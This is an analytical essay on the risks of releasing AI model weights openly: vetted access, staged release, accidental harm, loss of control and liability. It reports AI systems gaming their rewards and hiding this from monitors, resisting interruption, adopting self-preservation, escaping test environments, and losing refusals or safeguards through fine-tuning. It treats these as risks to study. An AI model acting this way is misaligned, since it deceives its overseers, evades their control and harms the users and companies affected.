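### Vetted access and hosted fine-tuning

Glasswing shows how much vetted access can achieve. Its partners found thousands of flaws while Anthropic kept control of the weights and could have closed the account of any partner who misused the model. In October Anthropic expanded the programme, merging it with another access scheme and creating three tiers of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Similarly, open-source maintainers can ask Z.ai to scan their code with a GLM model, so they don't need the weights or the hardware to run them.

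Vetted access works worse in an emergency. Hugging Face needed help within hours and had to give the model sensitive data. Advance approval would have solved the problem with the filters, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the data outside the company. Small firms and defenders in countries that a developer doesn't serve may never get approval. Developers could approve more customers, but that would make vetting harder and raise the chance of admitting an attacker.

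Hosted fine-tuning would let defenders adapt a model without downloading it. A bank could send examples of its own software and past security alerts, and the developer would train a custom version and run it for the bank. The developer could inspect the training data, test the finished agent and shut it down later. This would especially suit a predictor, because the developer could refuse to run RL that would turn it into a general hacking agent but still allow training on tasks such as estimating risks. However, the bank would have to trust the developer with its data and depend on one supplier. Inspection can also fail; researchers have used hosted fine-tuning services to remove models' safeguards.

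### What a two-week delay can do

In a staged release, a developer keeps control of a model for a period before releasing its weights openly. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected partners would get access first and that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. The safeguards included training the model to reject malicious tasks and systems that screened requests and monitored the model's work.

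The delay gave Z.ai time to cancel the release if it discovered a serious problem. It also gave partners a chance to scan important software before attackers had the weights. Fixing the flaws they find can prevent more harm than postponing the release does. Suppose attackers would do 10 units of harm a month with the model for six months, until a comparable model came out. Delaying the release by half a month prevents 5 units if the comparable model still comes out on the same date. If partners also use the two weeks to fix flaws that would have caused a fifth of the remaining 55 units, they prevent another 11.

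But two weeks is very little time for repairs. Maintainers added only 15 fixes to Anthropic's ledger in eight weeks. Under a policy due to start in January 2027, Anthropic plans to wait 30 days before disclosing serious flaws. Z.ai's partners could probably patch some of their own software, but they could hardly have fixed 2,436 flaws in other people's projects.

The delay also couldn't make the hosted safeguards last, because request screening, monitoring and the trusted-access scheme don't apply to downloaded copies. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modified or used the model. The refusal training remained in the weights, but Anthropic's tests a month later showed that it achieved little.

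A developer could make the period more useful by tying its end to conditions instead of a fixed date. For example, it might wait until maintainers had repaired most of the critical flaws the model had found, with a maximum delay so that one inactive project couldn't block the release forever. AISI describes a similar approach in which developers widen access in steps and watch for harm at each one.

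If the developer hosts a predictor before releasing its weights, customers can use it only as a predictor, so months without misuse would be little evidence about the agent that outsiders could later train. The developer would instead have to give some partners the weights on secure machines, pay them to turn the model into the strongest agent they could, and let defenders use that agent before anyone else could build it.

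## Harm that no user intends

An agent can also do damage that no user intended. Suppose a small company downloads a predictor and uses RL to turn it into a customer-service agent, with a reward for every complaint it closes. The agent may learn that deleting complaints is the fastest way to close them. It may also keep running after the company thinks it has stopped, for instance because it has learned to restart itself when interrupted.

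Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk as the added risk of intentional misuse, and their first step is to identify the people behind a threat. Accidents have no such people, but the formula for marginal risk still works because the expected harm with and without a release can include accidental damage. An attacker picks the best tool available, so releasing a weaker model adds little risk of misuse. But a stronger open agent elsewhere doesn't make a company's customer-service agent any safer, and the accidental damage done by the company's agent counts in full unless the company would have trained another model instead.

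### Two positions on loss of control

The most severe accidents are called loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Tse and colleagues leave this out of their list of risks because they find "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They will add it if the evidence changes.

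This exclusion applies only to the risk that openness adds, and the framework's red lines still include loss of control. Tse and colleagues also think openness worsens two kinds of accident: further training that erodes a model's safeguards by mistake, and a flaw in a popular base model that spreads to many products. One of their examples of such a flaw is an ability to game monitoring after deployment. A model with that ability already has part of what it would need to escape control, so this kind of accident overlaps with loss of control.

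Bengio and colleagues attribute the danger to agency itself. People can't state their goals precisely enough to rule out every harmful way of reaching them, and an agent that optimises hard will find the ways they failed to exclude. Almost any goal can also lead an agent to adopt instrumental goals such as self-preservation, so an agent given a harmless purpose may still cause harm. Even when a goal is well specified, the agent may learn a different one that happened to fit the training examples. If an agent can seize control of whatever issues its reward, the best way to maximise that reward is to do so and protect itself.

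They add that the less cautious the developer, the greater the risk of an accident. An open-weight release therefore lets the least careful trainer decide how much agency to add to the model, whatever that trainer intends.

The two sides differ mainly over what to do while evidence is lacking. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for great care when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. Tse and colleagues want evidence first, so that a disaster doesn't count against a release merely because someone can imagine it. But they acknowledge that developers can't easily track what happens to open models. This evidence would therefore be slow to appear even if the effect were real.

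The precautionary argument is also incomplete, because it applies at least as strongly to the closed developers who train the most capable agents. Showing that openness adds to the danger requires evidence that a release leads to more agents, less careful training or slower correction of mistakes.

### The International AI Safety Report

An expert review that Bengio chaired, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gives little direct support to either position. Its section on loss of control sets out three conditions for it: the AI system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. That section doesn't mention open weights. The section on open weights is mostly about misuse, but one clause warns that companies building on an open model inherit its flaws, including any ability to circumvent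 monitoring, and refers the reader to the section on loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes a similar division, treating open weights as a misuse problem and covering loss of control under a separate heading.

Training by outside parties can affect all three of the report's conditions. Reinforcement learning makes a model more persistent, which is a capability, and the choice of reward shapes its propensities. Whoever runs the agent also decides what it can access. The report highlights how critical the connected systems are, what resources the agent can use and which actions it is permitted to take. The developer of a closed model keeps some influence over all three conditions.

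The capability condition is the hardest for an outsider to meet. According to the report, agents in February 2026 could not yet operate alone for long enough to cause a loss of control, and the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of it. Agents have improved a lot since then, but a trainer with a modest budget can still mainly produce agents for short jobs. Most trainers who start from a predictor are therefore much more likely to cause an ordinary accident, such as a wiped database, than a loss of control.

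### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how often chat models complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Most of the runs used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

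The type of data mattered most. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs across seven models. Dolly, a similar collection, did so in 18 of 21 runs, and Code-Alpaca, which covers programming, in 15 of 21. The median rise in compliance with harmful requests was 22 percentage points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. Data for a specific task mostly changed compliance by only a few points, but a set of school maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. Fine-tuning all the weights weakened refusals more than LoRA did, and the resulting models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

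A trainer can't easily predict the result of a particular run. Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a trainer who checks one run and then retrains has to check again.

One explanation, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) takes from earlier research, is that safety training is shallow. It mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and a small part of the network, and later training can pull the model back towards what it learned from the much larger pretraining dataset.

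Developers may be able to limit the problem before release. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), fine-tuning three open models for one pass through the Dolly dataset made their answers substantially more harmful. The researchers repeated the test on pruned versions of the same models. After fine-tuning, the pruned version's harmfulness score was 88% lower than the unpruned version's for the smallest model (8 billion parameters), but only 32% lower for the largest (32 billion). Models that outsiders turn into strong agents are usually larger still.

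These results are better evidence about the risk of careless products than about the risk of loss of control. A model that stops refusing is easier for its users to misuse, but it hasn't acquired harmful aims of its own. The data used to train an agent to repair software also resembles task data more than it resembles Alpaca, so this training might leave refusals mostly intact, although it usually involves far more training than these experiments did. A true predictor may have no refusals to lose. Its trainer would have to add safety training from scratch, and a trainer who rewards the model only for closing complaints won't have done so.

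Other findings are closer to the accidents that worry Bengio and colleagues. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites two of them. Betley and colleagues found that training on one narrow task produced misaligned behaviour well beyond it, and Cloud and colleagues found that models passed on behavioural traits through seemingly unrelated data. The second finding matters to outside trainers because they often begin with records of other agents' work, and their models might pick up those agents' traits as well as the skills the trainers want.

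### Learning to pursue the reward

RL can also teach a model to get the reward without doing the task, as Composer 2.5's shortcuts during training showed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

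The report cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit such mistakes in feedback. Punishing the behaviour doesn't reliably stop it, since a model may learn to hide it from the monitor. A trainer without monitoring tools like Cursor's would see only a rising score and might think the customer-service agent was a great success.

### A thousand trainers

The number of trainers matters even if nearly all of them are careful. If n people independently train agents, and each has a probability p of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is

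P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 1,000 trainers independently has a 0.1% chance of causing unintended harm, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If a new release attracts 200 more trainers, it rises to 70%. These results depend heavily on the chance per trainer, which nobody has measured.

| Chance per trainer | 1,000 trainers | 1,200 trainers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63.2% | 69.9% | 6.7 points |
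| 0.01% | 9.5% | 11.3% | 1.8 points |
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points |

The release causes the whole increase only if none of the 200 people would have trained an agent without it. If all of them would have used another open model, there would have been 1,200 trainers anyway, and the release adds nothing to the chance. If 150 would have done so, the release raises the number of trainers from 1,150 to 1,200 and the chance from 68.4% to 69.9%.

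Switching models can still raise or lower the risk per trainer. Suppose all 200 would otherwise have used an existing agent, each with a 0.1% chance of an accident. If the new model is harder to control and the chance rises to 0.3%, the release raises P from 70% to 80%. If it has better safeguards and the chance falls to 0.05%, the release lowers P to 67%.

The formula assumes that accidents are independent, which is doubtful when many people start from the same weights. At the opposite extreme, there would be a 0.1% chance that the weights contain a hidden flaw that causes an accident for everyone who uses them. With 1,000 trainers, the chance of any accident would then be 0.1% instead of 63%, but all 1,000 would have accidents at once. The expected number of accidents is one in both cases. If flaws are shared, assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of at least one accident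 and greatly understates the chance of a mass failure. Tse and colleagues' worry about shared flaws concerns mass failure, which emergency services and insurers would find far harder to handle.

Accidents also differ in severity. Suppose 99 in 100 serious accidents cost $1 million and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, and the rare case accounts for 91% of it. If 200 extra trainers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident, they add 0.2 expected accidents, or about $2.2 million in expected cost. Nearly all of that comes from the few trainers who might connect an agent to something like a power grid or a payment system. An assessor should try to find out whether a release would attract such trainers, because another hundred hobbyists with isolated machines would hardly change the total.

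Even an average can mislead when the harm is loss of control. If a single accident could be irreversible, the chance of at least one accident matters more than the number of accidents, and a small probability p no longer settles the question.

### Escapes from closed developers' tests

Defenders of open weights can reply that the best-known escapes from test environments in 2026 involved closed developers' agents. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) describes such incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. These incidents are good evidence that keeping weights private doesn't prevent accidents. They also give Tse and colleagues some support, since the clearest warnings so far have not come from models that outsiders trained.

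The incidents at closed developers don't rule out added risk from open release. These developers have the most capable agents, test them intensively and sometimes publish what went wrong, whereas someone running a modified open model may not notice an escape and may have no reason to report one. The incidents also happened at companies with large safety teams, so less careful trainers are unlikely to do better once they have equally capable agents. Mistakes are harder to correct once the weights are public.

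A similar incident involved an open model, Kimi K3, which left a test environment, as the Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported in August. The model attacked nothing, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). The testers called its behaviour "specification gaming", meaning that it reached the required result in a way the test was meant to exclude, and AISI blamed the test's setup. The case is mild, and it involved the model as Moonshot AI trained it, so it provides no evidence about what training by others adds.

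### Safeguards for trainers who want them

With accidents, unlike misuse, the trainer usually wants to prevent the harm, which favours release. Tse and colleagues point out that even removable safeguards, such as a second model that screens requests and answers, still help against accidental misuse. The company with the customer-service agent would have good reason to keep such safeguards. A developer who publishes a predictor could therefore reduce accidents by including a guardrail, safe default permissions and tests for common forms of reward hacking, even though none of these would stop an attacker.

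Good intentions don't always prevent harm, especially when other people bear most of the damage. For example, a company might skip a month of tests on an agent to save money, and its customers could lose their records as a result.

Legal duties could correct some of this. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California's SB 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that frontier developers should report, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. Tse and colleagues write that someone who modifies a model becomes its "provider" under the EU code if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Turning a predictor into a capable agent could well meet that test.

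Such duties would be hard to enforce. Casper and colleagues warn that open models often pass through many stages of modification, sometimes in several countries, which makes it hard to determine who is accountable for harm. If the customer-service agent were built from one developer's predictor, another group's training records and a third group's environments, investigators might struggle to tell which of them introduced the fault. The company that chose the reward and gave the agent access to its database would be the easiest to identify but might be the least able to pay for the damage.
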